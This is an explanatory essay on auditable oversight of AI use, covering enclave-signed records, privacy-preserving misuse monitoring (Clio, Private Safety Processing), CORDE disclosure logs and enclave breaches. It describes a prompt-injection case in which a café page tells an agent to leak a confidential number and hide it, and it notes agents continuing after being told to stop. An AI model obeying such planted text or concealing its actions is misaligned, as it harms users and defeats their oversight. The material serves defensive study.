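*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* considers a public funding agency that uses a language model to score applications before a human panel decides. The agency keeps its detailed scoring rules secret so that applicants cannot tailor their applications to them. A rejected applicant may still want evidence that the agency used the model and rules it had adopted, and that it scored the application they submitted.

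In the proposed design, the agency publishes hashes of the model, the scoring rules and the prompt when it adopts its policy. Software removes hidden text from each application and keeps a report of anything suspicious. The model then scores the application in an enclave. The enclave signs a bundle containing the scores, the time, and hashes of the original application, the cleaned version, the model and the rules. An appeals board could use the bundle to detect the use of a different model or a later change to a score.

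The proposal is a design without experiments, and its claims are modest. The bundle does not show that the scores were fair or that the scoring rules were sensible. According to the paper, the agency would have a conflict of interest if it kept the list of approved hashes itself, and an independent custodian would be better.

A recent American case shows how such a record might help, and how officials could avoid it. ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) reports that a judge ruled against the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body associated with Elon Musk. DOGE staff had described using ChatGPT and diversity-related keywords to choose which grants to cancel. The ruling was under appeal in August. According to the American Historical Association's *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit* (2026), the details of DOGE's role came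 from sworn testimony and documents that the association and the other plaintiffs obtained through the lawsuit.

A signed bundle for each grant could have preserved evidence of the instructions the model received. But the design doesn't stop an official from consulting an ordinary chatbot and recording the result as a personal decision. A court can at least question that official under oath.

### What zero-knowledge oversight can and cannot do

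Ideally, the committee would learn only whether the agency had kept its promise, not a separate answer for each search. But Chiesa and colleagues proved that no method can do this for every claim that depends on an outside judgement. This is true even under a much weaker privacy requirement, which lets the checker learn part of the secret as long as it cannot recover a complete secret.

Checking the judgement can require seeing the secret, as with the drug company's molecule. An employer, for example, might want to know whether an employee is fit to work at heights. To have a second doctor check a doctor's conclusion, the employer would have to hand over the employee's medical records, which it is not supposed to have.

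The proof assumes an outside source whose answers are random, so no answer gives a clue to any other. Real medical opinions have patterns, which means a method could still exist for many particular claims.

Adding a second AI system does not help. In a proposal called debate, two AI systems argue in front of a judge, and an honest one is supposed to expose the other's errors. If both know the secret, a dishonest one can reveal it to the judge. If only one knows it, Chiesa and colleagues show that the judge and the debater who doesn't know it together face the same obstacle as a single checker, as long as that debater runs in a reasonable time.

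Signed answers remove the obstacle, as long as nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. The employee's side collects the doctor's signed answers and keeps them hidden along with the records. It then proves that the answers support the conclusion and that every signature is valid. The employer can check this proof without asking the doctor anything. A cheat may pass a single run of the basic protocol about three times in four, so the two sides repeat it. The chance of a cheat passing all of 100 runs is less than one in a trillion.

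The signer can be a doctor, a laboratory or a program in an enclave, and Chiesa and colleagues cite Rowstron's work as an example of an enclaved program. The two ideas could work together if an enclaved auditor read each of the agency's 10,000 searches and gave the agency a signed verdict on whether the search stayed within its warrant. The agency would keep the verdicts secret and prove to the committee that every search in the log had a favourable one, so the committee would learn one bit instead of up to 10,000.

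However, the theorem assumes that every signed answer is correct and that the source always gives the same answer to the same question. Rowstron's tests suggest that a language model may give different answers, so the agency could resubmit a bad search until the auditor approved it, unless the auditor signed only one verdict for each log entry.

Even then, an auditor with 95 percent accuracy would wrongly flag about 500 searches by an honest agency, so the agency could not prove that the auditor had cleared every search. The committee might instead accept a proof that the auditor had flagged no more than 600 searches. If the auditor's errors were independent, an agency with a hundred real violations would pass that test about two times in three.

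## Monitoring customers without reading their conversations: Clio and Private Safety Processing

Rowstron's auditor was a prototype, but AI companies already use models to read conversations that their staff are not meant to read. A company that runs a chatbot wants to know what people do with it and whether anyone is using it to prepare an attack, but it has usually promised customers that employees won't browse their conversations. So it has a model read them and gives employees a few selected facts. Here the company is the overseer, and its customers are the principals whose instructions it wants to check.

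### Patterns from a million conversations

Anthropic introduced an early system of this kind in December 2024, described in *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details. A request for help with a letter to a landlord in Leeds about damp in a child's bedroom might become "writing a complaint about housing". Software then turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups summaries with similar numbers, and drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. The model writes a title and description for each remaining group, checks the descriptions for anything private, and sorts the groups into broader categories. An analyst can start from "writing" and click through to "complaint letters" without opening a conversation.

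To test Clio's accuracy, the team generated nearly 20,000 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94 percent accuracy, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. This score is for the overall mix, so Clio could miss a rare use and still score well. To test privacy, the team had a model look for personal details after each stage. These details became rarer at each stage and had almost disappeared from the final descriptions. But the model doing the checking may have missed the same details that Clio's own models missed.

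Anthropic ran Clio on a million conversations from the free and paid consumer versions of Claude and found that software development was the most common use. It also used Clio to look for abuse, and in one case found a network of accounts producing spam to push websites up the search rankings, although each request looked harmless by itself. Anthropic included some business traffic in its safety investigations but left out organisations with zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider keeps no copy of prompts or answers. Clio therefore missed some of the customers with the most sensitive work.

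Since February 2025 Anthropic has used Clio for its Economic Index, which tracks the kinds of work people do with Claude. Other researchers have found weaknesses in Clio's privacy protection. *Cliopatra* (2026) showed that an attacker who knows a little about someone can plant invented conversations similar to that person's. The planted conversations help the group reach the minimum size, and the published description may then reveal private information from the person's real conversation. The model that checks descriptions often failed to detect such leaks.

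Differential privacy protects against this attack because its guarantee holds whatever the other records contain. *Urania* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses it at each stage of a similar system. The system adds noise when it groups the conversations and again when it counts keywords in each group, and it keeps only keywords whose noisy count is high enough. A model then writes each group's description from these keywords alone. The descriptions lose some detail, but the limit on what they reveal no longer depends on a model's judgement.

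These systems are good for finding out what many people do, but poor at finding the few who do something seriously wrong. If the intelligence agency made ten warrantless searches among 10,000, Clio would probably drop them for being too few, and Urania's noise would hide them. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) notes that investigating suspected abuse may require more context than aggregate patterns provide.

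### Looking for misuse across several requests

OpenAI offers zero data retention to approved business customers. Its automated safety checks used to look at each of these customers' requests separately, because OpenAI kept no earlier requests for comparison. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes how requests that look like ordinary research one at a time can together reveal an attempted cyberattack. For example, someone at an engineering firm might ask on Monday how a certain valve controller checks passwords, on Wednesday for a program that finds such controllers online, and on Friday how to keep the program out of the controllers' logs.

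In August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* previewed Private Safety Processing, which examines related requests together. OpenAI wants it to catch people who repeatedly probe a model's safeguards or spread an attack over several accounts, and AI agents that continue after a user tells them to stop.

A program can't recognise a pattern over several days unless somebody keeps a record of those days. Under zero data retention, customers keep the record on computers they control, which OpenAI's documentation makes a condition of the service. OpenAI has also been developing an option to store the conversations on its own computers, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. The phrase "zero data retention" can therefore mislead outsiders, because a full record exists, although OpenAI doesn't hold a copy it can read.

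When the system finds a possible risk, OpenAI receives the category of activity and its severity, such as "cyberattack, high" for the engineering firm. OpenAI can use the alert to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff can't read the conversations, even the flagged ones. The customer receives a fuller alert and can look up the requests in its own records. If it wants to appeal or help with an investigation, it can send OpenAI the relevant parts.

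OpenAI makes an exception for images flagged as apparent child sexual abuse, which it keeps for staff to review because American law requires it to report such images. The scheme also excludes consumer ChatGPT accounts, which never had zero data retention. According to IntuitionLabs, OpenAI reserves the right to override zero data retention for particular models if it gives affected customers written notice.

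### What an alert gives away

OpenAI's technical white paper followed on 22 September. Shiina and colleagues report that it sets a fixed list of signals and limits what each review can disclose, but that the total disclosed over many reviews remains an open problem. As a rough example, if OpenAI used eight categories and four severity levels, each review would have 33 possible results, including "no alert", and could reveal about 5 bits. Most reviews presumably find nothing. If one in a thousand raised an alert, the average would be at most about 0.016 bits per review, but a million reviews could still reveal about 16,000 bits.

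That is far too little to reconstruct the conversations, but it could show OpenAI in which weeks a bank's security team was studying attacks. A customer might consider that confidential too.

Such a short alert also causes problems for OpenAI. A security team testing its own network and a thief attacking someone else's might both produce "cyberattack, high". An innocent customer can clear its name by sharing the conversations, but it then gives up some of the privacy it signed up for. If a guilty customer refuses to share them, OpenAI has to decide what to do based on a category and a severity level. The abstract of *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a conference talk by Tetali, the head of the OpenAI team that builds these systems, lists appeals among the remaining challenges.

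The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), thinks the design is feasible because security teams have long worked with derived signals, and that verification is the hard part. He argues that zero data retention shifts the work of investigating to the customer. This suits a company with a rogue employee, since it knows its staff and can read the requests, but it is much less suitable when the company's directors ordered the misuse.

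### Private Inference

Customer-controlled keys prevent OpenAI's staff from reading stored conversations. But the safety system and the model that answers the request both need the text in readable form. While they process it, a customer without further protection has to trust OpenAI not to let anyone else see it. OpenAI promised this in its August post but gave customers no technical way to check.

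Private Inference is meant to provide one for the model. It runs the model in secure enclaves, and customers can check the software by remote attestation. OpenAI announced it on 29 September, together with Private Safety Processing, as part of a package called Private Intelligence. On 25 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI had begun testing Private Inference with a small group of customers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that the product was still in alpha and that OpenAI was building capacity for a wider release but had given no date.

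Private Inference keeps OpenAI from reading a request while the model works on it, and Private Safety Processing allows a later review without letting staff see what was reviewed. Each also makes the other harder to implement. If nobody at OpenAI can see inside the enclave, the safety check has to run in a protected place too, and its alerts have to get out. Any route out for an alert could also carry a customer's secrets if someone changed the code, so the customer would need evidence about the checking program as well as the model.

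An attestation can supply that evidence if someone has examined the program. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, explains that public logs can preserve attestations and code changes, so an auditor can later work out what ran on a given day. These logs are useful because the software changes often, and someone has to approve the new hash that each update produces. Miller wrote after failures at smaller private-inference companies, which suggest that enclaves alone are not enough.

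### The case for keeping the conversations

Anthropic took a different approach in the summer of 2026, when it began keeping business customers' conversations with its most capable models for 30 days. It called these "covered models". Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) names Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the policy also applied to future models with similar abilities.

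The policy had a serious safety rationale. Someone who can read the conversation behind an alert can check whether the alert was right before cutting off a customer. They can also look for accomplices and notice a new method of attack that fits no existing category. If an intruder has taken over a customer's account, the provider can investigate without waiting for the customer to find the relevant records. If the customer itself is responsible for the misuse, the provider has evidence that the customer cannot delete.

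The objections were serious too. A second copy of the data gives thieves another target and courts another place to demand records from. OpenAI argued that compulsory retention conflicts with many organisations' security obligations and with their promises to the people they serve. A hospital, for example, may not be free to let an AI company keep patients' details for a month, however good the company's reasons. Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI прагне перевершити Anthropic за допомогою нових засобів захисту конфіденційності клієнтів* that the policy deeply concerned businesses that handle a lot of confidential data.

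The companies' approaches have since become more similar. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps conversations in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated monitoring sends any alerts directly to the customer, and Anthropic's staff do not review the conversations, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026). Anthropic planned to release the system in stages by late autumn. In the meantime, eligible business customers could use Fable 5 without Anthropic keeping their data. Anthropic does not charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud company for storage and traffic.

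| | Anthropic's 30-day retention | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the conversations | Anthropic | the customer, or OpenAI under the customer's keys | the customer, in its own cloud account |
| Who learns of a possible violation | Anthropic | OpenAI gets the category and severity, the customer a fuller alert | the customer |
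| Who can investigate the content | Anthropic | the customer, and OpenAI if the customer shares it | the customer |

The newer designs are better for a hospital whose main fear is a leak. They are much less useful to an overseer who suspects the customer, because the customer keeps the evidence and might delete Wednesday's request, or replace it with something harmless, before anyone compares it with Friday's.

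The provider could guard against this by keeping a cryptographic commitment to each conversation while the customer keeps the text. An investigator could then detect missing or altered conversations, but not requests the customer sent to another company's model.

### Writing down what leaves the enclave

The customer also needs a way to check the provider, which might send out more data than it admits. CORDE (Confine-OR-Declare Enforcement), a system that Shiina and colleagues built at the company Acompany in November 2026, keeps a user's data in the enclave by default. Before any of it can go to the provider or a third party, the software must record the exact content, the recipient and the reason in a log that the user can inspect.

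Shiina and colleagues demonstrated CORDE with an AI agent that can fetch web pages. A user gave the agent a confidential reference number and told it not to send the number to anyone. Later the user asked for a café's opening hours. The café's page contained a hidden instruction to send the number to a "verification" address and not mention doing so. The agent sent the number and then replied with only the opening hours.

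CORDE did not prevent the leak, but the log showed the user exactly what the agent had sent and where. The user complained to the provider without revealing the number. A second agent, running inside the enclave, then read the saved conversation and traced the leak to the café's page. It wrote the provider a short report that explained the cause but omitted the number. The software logged this report before releasing it, so the user could read everything the provider had received.

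The software enforces the order of these steps by labelling data. A user's data, and anything computed from it, carries that user's label. The functions that send data out accept only items with a second label, "declared", which the software attaches once the log has confirmed the entry. They also check that the recipient matches the one in the log, and they can use each declared item only once. A separate program checks that the agent's code can't get around these rules, for example by writing private data to a file. In the tests, this program took less than eight minutes to check the code and the software libraries it uses.

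### The split-view problem

A log is of little use if the provider can show different people different versions of it, which is known as the split-view problem. Suppose a provider runs two copies of the logging software, Log A and Log B. It records in Log A that it sent Anna's question to an advertising company. When Anna asks for her records, the provider connects her to Log B, which has no such entry. Both copies pass remote attestation because both run the approved software in genuine enclaves. Checking Log B for changes would not reveal the missing entry either, because nobody has tampered with that log.

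The usual remedy is to compare logs, as a court and a committee could, or to have independent witnesses monitor them. But Anna may not know any other customers, and her records are private. CORDE instead ties the enclave that handles her data to one particular log.

1. When Log A starts, it creates a pair of keys inside its enclave. The private key never leaves, and the public key serves as the log's identity.

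2. The enclave that runs the model receives one log's public key when it starts. It sends all its entries to that log and can't switch to another.

3. Before Anna sends any data, her software uses remote attestation to check the model's enclave and asks which log it uses. It saves Log A's public key.

4. When Anna later wants her records, her software sends a fresh nonce. The log signs the nonce together with the number of her latest entry, say 57. Her software checks the signature against the saved key and makes sure that it has received all the entries from 1 to 57.

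If the provider connects Anna to Log B, the signature will be wrong, because Log B doesn't have Log A's private key. The nonce prevents the provider from replaying an old response from when Anna had only 50 entries. If the provider removes entry 31, her software will detect the gap.

The provider might also try to open Anna's saved conversation in another enclave while she is offline. CORDE prevents this by having the log hold the key to her conversations. The log releases the key only to enclaves that run the approved software and are tied to the same log.

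Together, these checks give Anna something close to record completeness. If the hardware and software work as intended, she can verify that the log has an entry for every piece of data that left the enclave, without relying on a witness to notice an omission.

### The delay and the remaining trust

Shiina and colleagues measured how much CORDE's log slows an agent on AppWorld, a benchmark that imitates services such as Amazon and Spotify. They ran the same 723 tasks with and without the log, using an open model with 32 billion weights on one H100. The average task took 153.66 seconds without the log and 154.34 seconds with it, an increase of 0.44 percent. A task involved about 18.5 requests to outside services, and each log entry took 43 milliseconds.

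The delay is such a small share partly because the model was slow. If a faster model finished each task in 15 seconds and made the same number of requests, logging would add about 5 percent, which most people would still accept. The agent completed only 96 of the tasks both with and without the log, so logging doesn't seem to have hindered it. The log matched all 13,402 requests the imitation services received.

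In another test, the log could save about 877 entries per second, enough for about 7,300 agents working at once. A large provider could run a separate log for each business customer.

Anna still has to trust the chip makers, the program that runs the model, and whoever reviewed the code. The tests checked that the system refused to send data when the log failed to save an entry, but they are not a formal proof. A dishonest provider could hide a secret in an innocent-looking entry, or log a message that only the provider can decrypt. Shiina and colleagues assume that a provider would avoid this because the entry would remain as evidence. That may be reasonable for a company that depends on its reputation, as long as someone reads the log. An agent that makes 18 outside requests per task produces many entries, and most users will not look at them until something goes wrong.

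The provider could also destroy the log. Anna would then get an error instead of a false record, but she couldn't tell whether the provider had hidden something or its computer had simply failed. A court that received such an error could at least demand an explanation.

### If a court or legislature received the alerts

The intelligence agency would be a customer in all these systems. Anthropic receives Clio's results and decides which patterns to publish. OpenAI and the customer share the alerts from Private Safety Processing, and CORDE opens its log to the user. If the agency's director ordered illegal searches, a full alert sent to the agency would inform the director. OpenAI might see the alert's category and severity, but it could not read the search about J. Novak, and it might lose a contract if it reported the matter.

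A court, unlike the provider, could order the agency to produce the conversation, which would make a short alert much more useful. A judge who received "possible search without a warrant, search 212" could order the agency to open the record, then check it against the commitment the provider had kept. A human would need to read only the searches that triggered alerts.

The alerts would have to change, because AI companies now look for violations of their own rules, such as seeking help with cyberattacks, and an agency can break the law without breaking those rules. A legislature would have to define what counts as a violation, and someone outside the provider would have to test how often the system misses one or raises a false alarm. The checking program would also need the court's list of valid warrants.

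The system would also need to stop the provider or the agency from withholding alerts. The enclave could number its reports and send one directly to the court each week, even when it had found nothing. A gap in the numbers would reveal a missing report. The court would need to fix the log's public key in advance, as Anna does, so that the agency couldn't direct it to a second log.

CORDE would also have to be changed to log every answer before the analyst receives it, and the court would have to be able to read the log. CORDE treats the agency's analyst as the user, so an encrypted answer sent only to the analyst doesn't count as a disclosure, and the analyst could search Novak's messages repeatedly without creating a log entry. At 43 milliseconds per entry, logging 10,000 searches in a year would add only about seven minutes of waiting.

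A parliamentary committee would need less detail than a court. An alert that mentioned a specific operation could endanger it, but the committee could receive the number of searches, the number of alerts, and the number of searches the court found illegal. It could then tell whether the court was investigating the alerts or ignoring them. Neither the committee nor the court would see searches run on a second system outside the enclave.

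Extending this arrangement to everyone would be dangerous. A system that reported a newspaper's or an opposition party's AI use to a state body would be a surveillance system, and the state could gradually add categories to it. There is a good case for limiting it to AI use by government agencies, which already answer to a court or legislature. A law would have to require the reporting, because an agency free to choose its provider would have little reason to pick one that reported to a judge.

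## When enclave services failed: the incidents of November 2026

An enclave that sends alerts to a court would have to work every day while the company running it serves customers and updates its software. Several small companies already sell inference in enclaves under these conditions. In November 2026, two of them, Phala and NEAR AI, reported break-ins. Neither break-in required the intruders to defeat the protective hardware.

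### Two million planted secrets

The trouble at Phala was part of a wider problem. Many businesses reach AI models through an aggregator such as OpenRouter, which passes each request to one of many providers. Customers can ask for zero data retention, but they can't see whether the provider complies.

Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, tested this from the outside. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reported that Dragos researchers sent about two million prompts containing secrets to popular AI services between July and November and watched for anyone who used the secrets. The secrets were web links and login details for an empty Amazon cloud account, bait that security researchers call canary tokens. Because each secret appeared in only one prompt, any use of it showed which prompt someone had read.

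A canary exposes a leak only if the thief tries the login details planted in it, which is one reason to send so many canaries. Suppose a provider leaks one request in 1,000, and the thief tries a tenth of the login details in the leaked requests. Each canary then has one chance in 10,000 of exposing the leak. By the formula for random checks, 10,000 canaries would expose it with a probability of about 63 percent, and 30,000 with a probability of about 95 percent. Canaries can't detect a thief who reads the requests but never uses the login details, so Dragos's findings are a minimum.

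The researchers found that attackers had been stealing data from three providers, in one case since mid-July. *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that none of the three knew until Dragos told them, and that some of the stolen requests carried the zero-data-retention flag. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Moore: "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside."

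Other leaks happened without a break-in. On one marketplace, sellers offered models at the lowest prices and logged incoming requests. One seller added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt, so its customers could not know what instructions the model was following. A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos did not name, opened the secret links in more than half of the planted prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked as not to be collected or retained. In one case, someone posted a link in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. The Hacker News explains that whoever posted it must have been reading a stored copy of the prompt.

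On 22 November, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn the zero-data-retention label from 125 endpoints, each of which gives access to one model at one provider. Some of these had failed the researchers' tests, and OpenRouter removed others as a precaution. It found no breach of its own systems.

OpenRouter had not named the three providers by 1 December, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Miller writes that they were "apparently" AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala, but the evidence is a post on X. They may not be the three that Dragos found breached. OpenRouter also links to a notice from another provider, Together, about prompts that leaked in June and July.

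An overseer could use canaries to check whether records are complete, because canaries work without the cooperation of the party being tested. With a court's help, the parliamentary committee could slip messages from an invented citizen into the intelligence agency's collection, including a link that nobody outside the agency would see. If someone opened the link and the log contained no search that could have found those messages, the committee would know that the log was incomplete. The test would miss analysts who never opened links, so a clean result would be only weak evidence that the log was complete.

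### Phala's developer mode

Phala sells only enclave-based inference. Its product page, *Private Inference*, describes privacy as "a property of the build, not a promise". The company offers remote attestation and a signed receipt with each answer. In principle this is much stronger than an ordinary zero-data-retention contract, because anyone can read the published code and check whether it stores prompts.

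All of this assumes that customers' requests actually run under the enclave's protection. Miller reports that the breached server was in a developer bypass mode, which lets developers work on the software without the full protection, and thinks a properly used enclave should have stopped the theft. Steve Phillips, an open source developer, had previously reported similar cases in which Phala's production traffic passed through software left in this mode.

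A customer's best defence is to check the attestation of every server, but a customer who uses an aggregator may have to rely on it to do this. A check made only when the system starts would not warn a customer whose later requests went to a different server. In September 2026 Cohere, a Canadian AI company, launched an enclave service that it said would keep even its own staff from seeing customers' data. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, notes that it was not entirely clear whether verification took place for every request or only when the system started.

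The failure led Phala to lose its traffic from OpenRouter, which had supplied most of its total. Miller puts this traffic at 40 to 75 billion tokens a day in the month before 11 November. On that day it was down to 648,000 tokens, according to Phala, and Miller found none afterwards. Fear of such a loss gives a commercial provider a strong reason to be careful, but an intelligence agency that runs its own model lacks this reason because it has no customers to lose.

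Enclave services carry at most 0.5 percent of OpenRouter's traffic, so Miller considers them overrepresented among the three removed providers. One company is far too small a sample to show that enclaves make a service less safe. A small company may have few people working to keep intruders out, whatever hardware it uses.

Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) had disclosed a different problem on 1 June. A flaw in the company's cloud management interface had let an attacker make unauthorised changes to some customers' enclaves, and the attacker may have read secrets stored there. Phala fixed the flaw and told the affected customers to replace those enclaves and any secrets stored in them.

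### Flawed software inside NEAR AI's enclave

NEAR AI had the enclave's protection switched on. Its *Security Incident Report* (2026), published on 9 November, attributes the intrusion to a flaw in SGLang, the open source program that ran its models. SGLang was inside the enclave and had to read customers' requests to answer them. On 8 November, the intruder could have seen requests while one server processed them, including those in confidential mode.

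The intruder also reached systems outside the enclave. The breach exposed account details, such as names and email addresses, for about 100 users. Chat histories, settings and logs leaked from 18 AI agents on an older system that had never used enclaves. The company found no sign that anyone had read stored conversations from its private chat service. It fixed the flaw on all its servers and replaced the exposed credentials.

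NEAR AI explains that confidential computing, the industry's name for this kind of protection, guards data against the machine's operator but not against a flaw in the software inside the enclave. Attestation shows that an enclave loaded the approved program, but it would still show this after an intruder had taken control of that program.

| Incident | What customers were relying on | What was wrong |
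|---|---|---|
| Phala, June 2026 | Only the customer can change an enclave's set-up | The management interface allowed others to change it |
| Phala, November 2026 | Requests run under the enclave's protection | A production server was in developer bypass mode |
| NEAR AI, November 2026 | The approved software is safe | The software had a serious flaw |

An overseer can reduce the risk of flawed software by giving the enclave less to do. A program that runs a language model is large, and its developers update it often. A program that compares each of the agency's log entries with a list of warrants could be short enough for the committee's experts to read in a day, and would rarely need to change. If the two ran in separate enclaves, a flaw in the larger program would not let an intruder alter the smaller one's results. An AI auditor like Rowstron's would not have this advantage, because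 it needs a language model to do its checking.

### Who examines the code

Volunteers do most of the searching for such flaws. They read the public code, collect the attestations and look for ways the operator could change what runs without the attestation showing it. Miller, who does this work himself, knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, and of no provider whose bug bounty (payment to outsiders who report flaws) covers private inference.

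The professional audit covered dstack, the software on which both Phala and NEAR AI built their services. Phala says in its documentation that the security firm zkSecurity assigned two consultants to the audit from 26 May to 13 June 2025, a combined total of at most 30 working days. They examined, among other things, the security differences between dstack's production and development versions. Such an audit can show that a development version is unsafe for real customers, but it can't stop a company from using one the following year.

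zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* called the work a solid entry point and recommended further audits of several parts it had not reviewed. One was the program that checks whether an attestation is genuine. In January 2026, an outside researcher reported faults in that program. Phala's *dstack security update attestation pipeline hardening* (2026) rated the worst of them critical, because the program could have accepted attestations from an unauthorised source. Phala had fixed it by February.

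Volunteers came close to preventing the break-in at NEAR AI. The company teemoon, which makes an Android app for the service, has reviewed every version of NEAR AI's software since July. In August and September its reviewers noted that part of SGLang was poorly protected, but they missed two other faults that the intruder also needed.

Volunteers also missed a weakness in Venice, a service that resells private inference. In November a researcher known as KTibow showed that an insider at Venice, or someone who broke into its servers, could bypass its end-to-end encryption and read the model's answers. Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March, including one by Miller, had not found it. If each review had had an independent 50 percent chance of finding it, all four would have missed it only about 6 percent of the time. More likely, the weakness was hard to see or the reviewers were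 all looking for the same kinds of fault.

### What open code is worth

Defenders of these services can reply that outsiders found most of these problems because they had something to examine. NEAR AI keeps its code and the settings of its confidential service public, so that anyone can verify what is running. Outsiders could therefore trace the break-in to particular faults and work out what teemoon's reviewers had overlooked. An ordinary provider's customers have only a privacy policy to go on, and Dragos needed months of tests with planted secrets to find out that some providers were not following theirs. Cohere also plans to publish the software behind its service, so that independent auditors can confirm that it does not log or leak data.

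I find no answer in this to the problem of time, however.

The first warning about NEAR AI's software came about three months before the break-in. Intruders can see a published weakness as easily as volunteers can. Public evidence helps only if someone has time to study it and the company acts on what they find.

The agency's committee might not get even this benefit. Intelligence agencies usually classify their software, so teemoon and KTibow could not read it. The committee would need its own reviewers with security clearances and the power to stop the system until the agency had fixed a fault. The committee could also reward agency staff who reported faults.

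### When the operator is the one under audit

In 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a machine could defeat its enclaves' protection. Intel and AMD have said that this protection does not cover such attacks. Phala (2025) told its customers that they remained safe because an attacker would need direct access to a running server. It added that attestation alone does not prove where a customer's work is running.

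This position is fairly reasonable for an ordinary customer. Engineers designed enclaves for people who send data to someone else's computer and worry that the operator might look at it. A large cloud company guards its buildings and would risk its whole business by tampering with its own machines to read one hospital's records.

But if the intelligence agency runs the model in its own building, the operator is the party the committee wants to check. The agency has the machine, skilled technicians and plenty of time. A valid attestation would show that a genuine chip had loaded the approved program, but not whether the chip was in a guarded room or on a laboratory bench. Moving the machine to the committee's offices would reverse the problem, because the committee's staff would have physical access to the agency's secrets. The two sides could instead keep the machine in a room that neither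 can enter alone, with seals on the case and an inspector to confirm which chip is inside.

Parties other than the operator could also undermine the check. Kerner explains that at Cohere, Intel's Trust Authority confirms that each machine matches a configuration approved by Cohere, Intel and Nvidia. A customer who relies on this confirmation trusts all three companies. The committee would have to consider what each party could do if it secretly helped the agency.

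| Party | What it could do for the agency | What the committee could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| The chip maker | Certify a signing key that is not inside a genuine enclave, so that an ordinary computer could produce valid attestations | Require matching results from two makers' chips |
| The service that checks attestations | Approve one that it should reject | Check the signatures itself |
| Whoever houses the machine | Tamper with the hardware | Insist on joint custody |
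| The software's developers | Leave a hidden weakness in the approved program | Choose its own reviewers and keep the program short |

Requiring chips from two makers helps least when one government can influence both. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies, and the US government became a major shareholder in Intel in 2025. Owning shares doesn't give officials access to Intel's signing keys, but a government might try to obtain a false certificate through a secret legal order or an appeal to national security.

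A committee overseeing its own country's agency could probably accept this risk. A false certificate would require help from people at the chip maker, who might refuse or reveal the plan, and the company would lose sales around the world if it were discovered. An agency that wanted to hide a search would find it much easier to run a second copy of the model outside the enclave. A foreign government checking American compliance with a treaty would have far more reason to worry about the chips, which is why some researchers have looked for designs that don't require either side to trust any processor.

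## Checking a whole data centre when neither side trusts the other's chips

Suppose two rival states sign a treaty that lets each use its largest AI data centres to answer customers' requests, but not to train more powerful models. Each wants to check the other, but neither will accept evidence that requires trusting the other's chips. Even a valid proof for every declared request would not be enough, because a state could also train a model on the same machines without declaring it.

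*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a way to close this gap by monitoring the building's cables. A data centre may contain 100,000 AI chips, but their results have to leave through a limited number of optical fibres. A device on those fibres would record a fingerprint of everything that passed through them, whether or not the state had declared the work that produced it.

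### Three goals that need different evidence

The paper uses goals from a 2025 report by Baker and colleagues. Inspectors may want to confirm that a state did its declared work as stated, that this work obeys the rules, or that the state declared all its work. A state that trained a forbidden model and declared every step would pass the checks for accuracy and undeclared work while breaking the treaty.

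The device provides evidence of whether the declarations are accurate and whether any work went undeclared. Somebody must later examine the content of the declared work to determine whether it obeys the rules. The device also can't detect an undeclared second data centre.

### From the cable to the fingerprint

Requests usually reach a data centre encrypted, and a gateway at the edge decrypts them. The device sits between this gateway and the internal network that carries requests to individual machines. Answers also pass through the device on their way out. Data travel in packets, each with a payload, such as part of an answer, and a header containing addresses and technical settings.

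1. The device overwrites the parts of the header that the sender can choose freely, because they could carry a hidden message. Someone who chooses port 5000 or port 5001 for a connection has sent one bit. At 1,000 connections per second, this adds up to about 10 megabytes a day.

2. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, since the gaps between packets could also carry a message.

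3. It hashes the payloads in groups and sends only the hashes to the inspecting state. The inspected state keeps the payloads.

The inspectors can later pick any hash and demand the data behind it. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token, and the first two answers had 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash then covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The inspected state sends both prompts and both answers to a secure facility, which reruns the model, rebuilds the 150 packets, hashes them and compares the result with the original hash. The inspectors learn whether the hashes match but do not see the text. As with the sampled replay of a provider's answers, a few thousand random checks can expose even fairly rare false records.

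The paper leaves the design of this facility to others. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) proposes a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. Harack thinks today's enclaves are probably secure enough to protect commercial secrets but might not withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

The inspectors might also try to guess the text from the hashes, as a journalist could with the agency's log entries if those were hashed without a nonce. The paper estimates that one chip of the kind used for Bitcoin mining could make about 5 × 10²⁰ guesses in a month. If only about 1,000 tokens could plausibly follow each previous one, that is enough guesses to recover nearly seven tokens of ordinary text. Hashing 100 packets together would make the text far too long to guess.

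### Letting each side watch the other's parts

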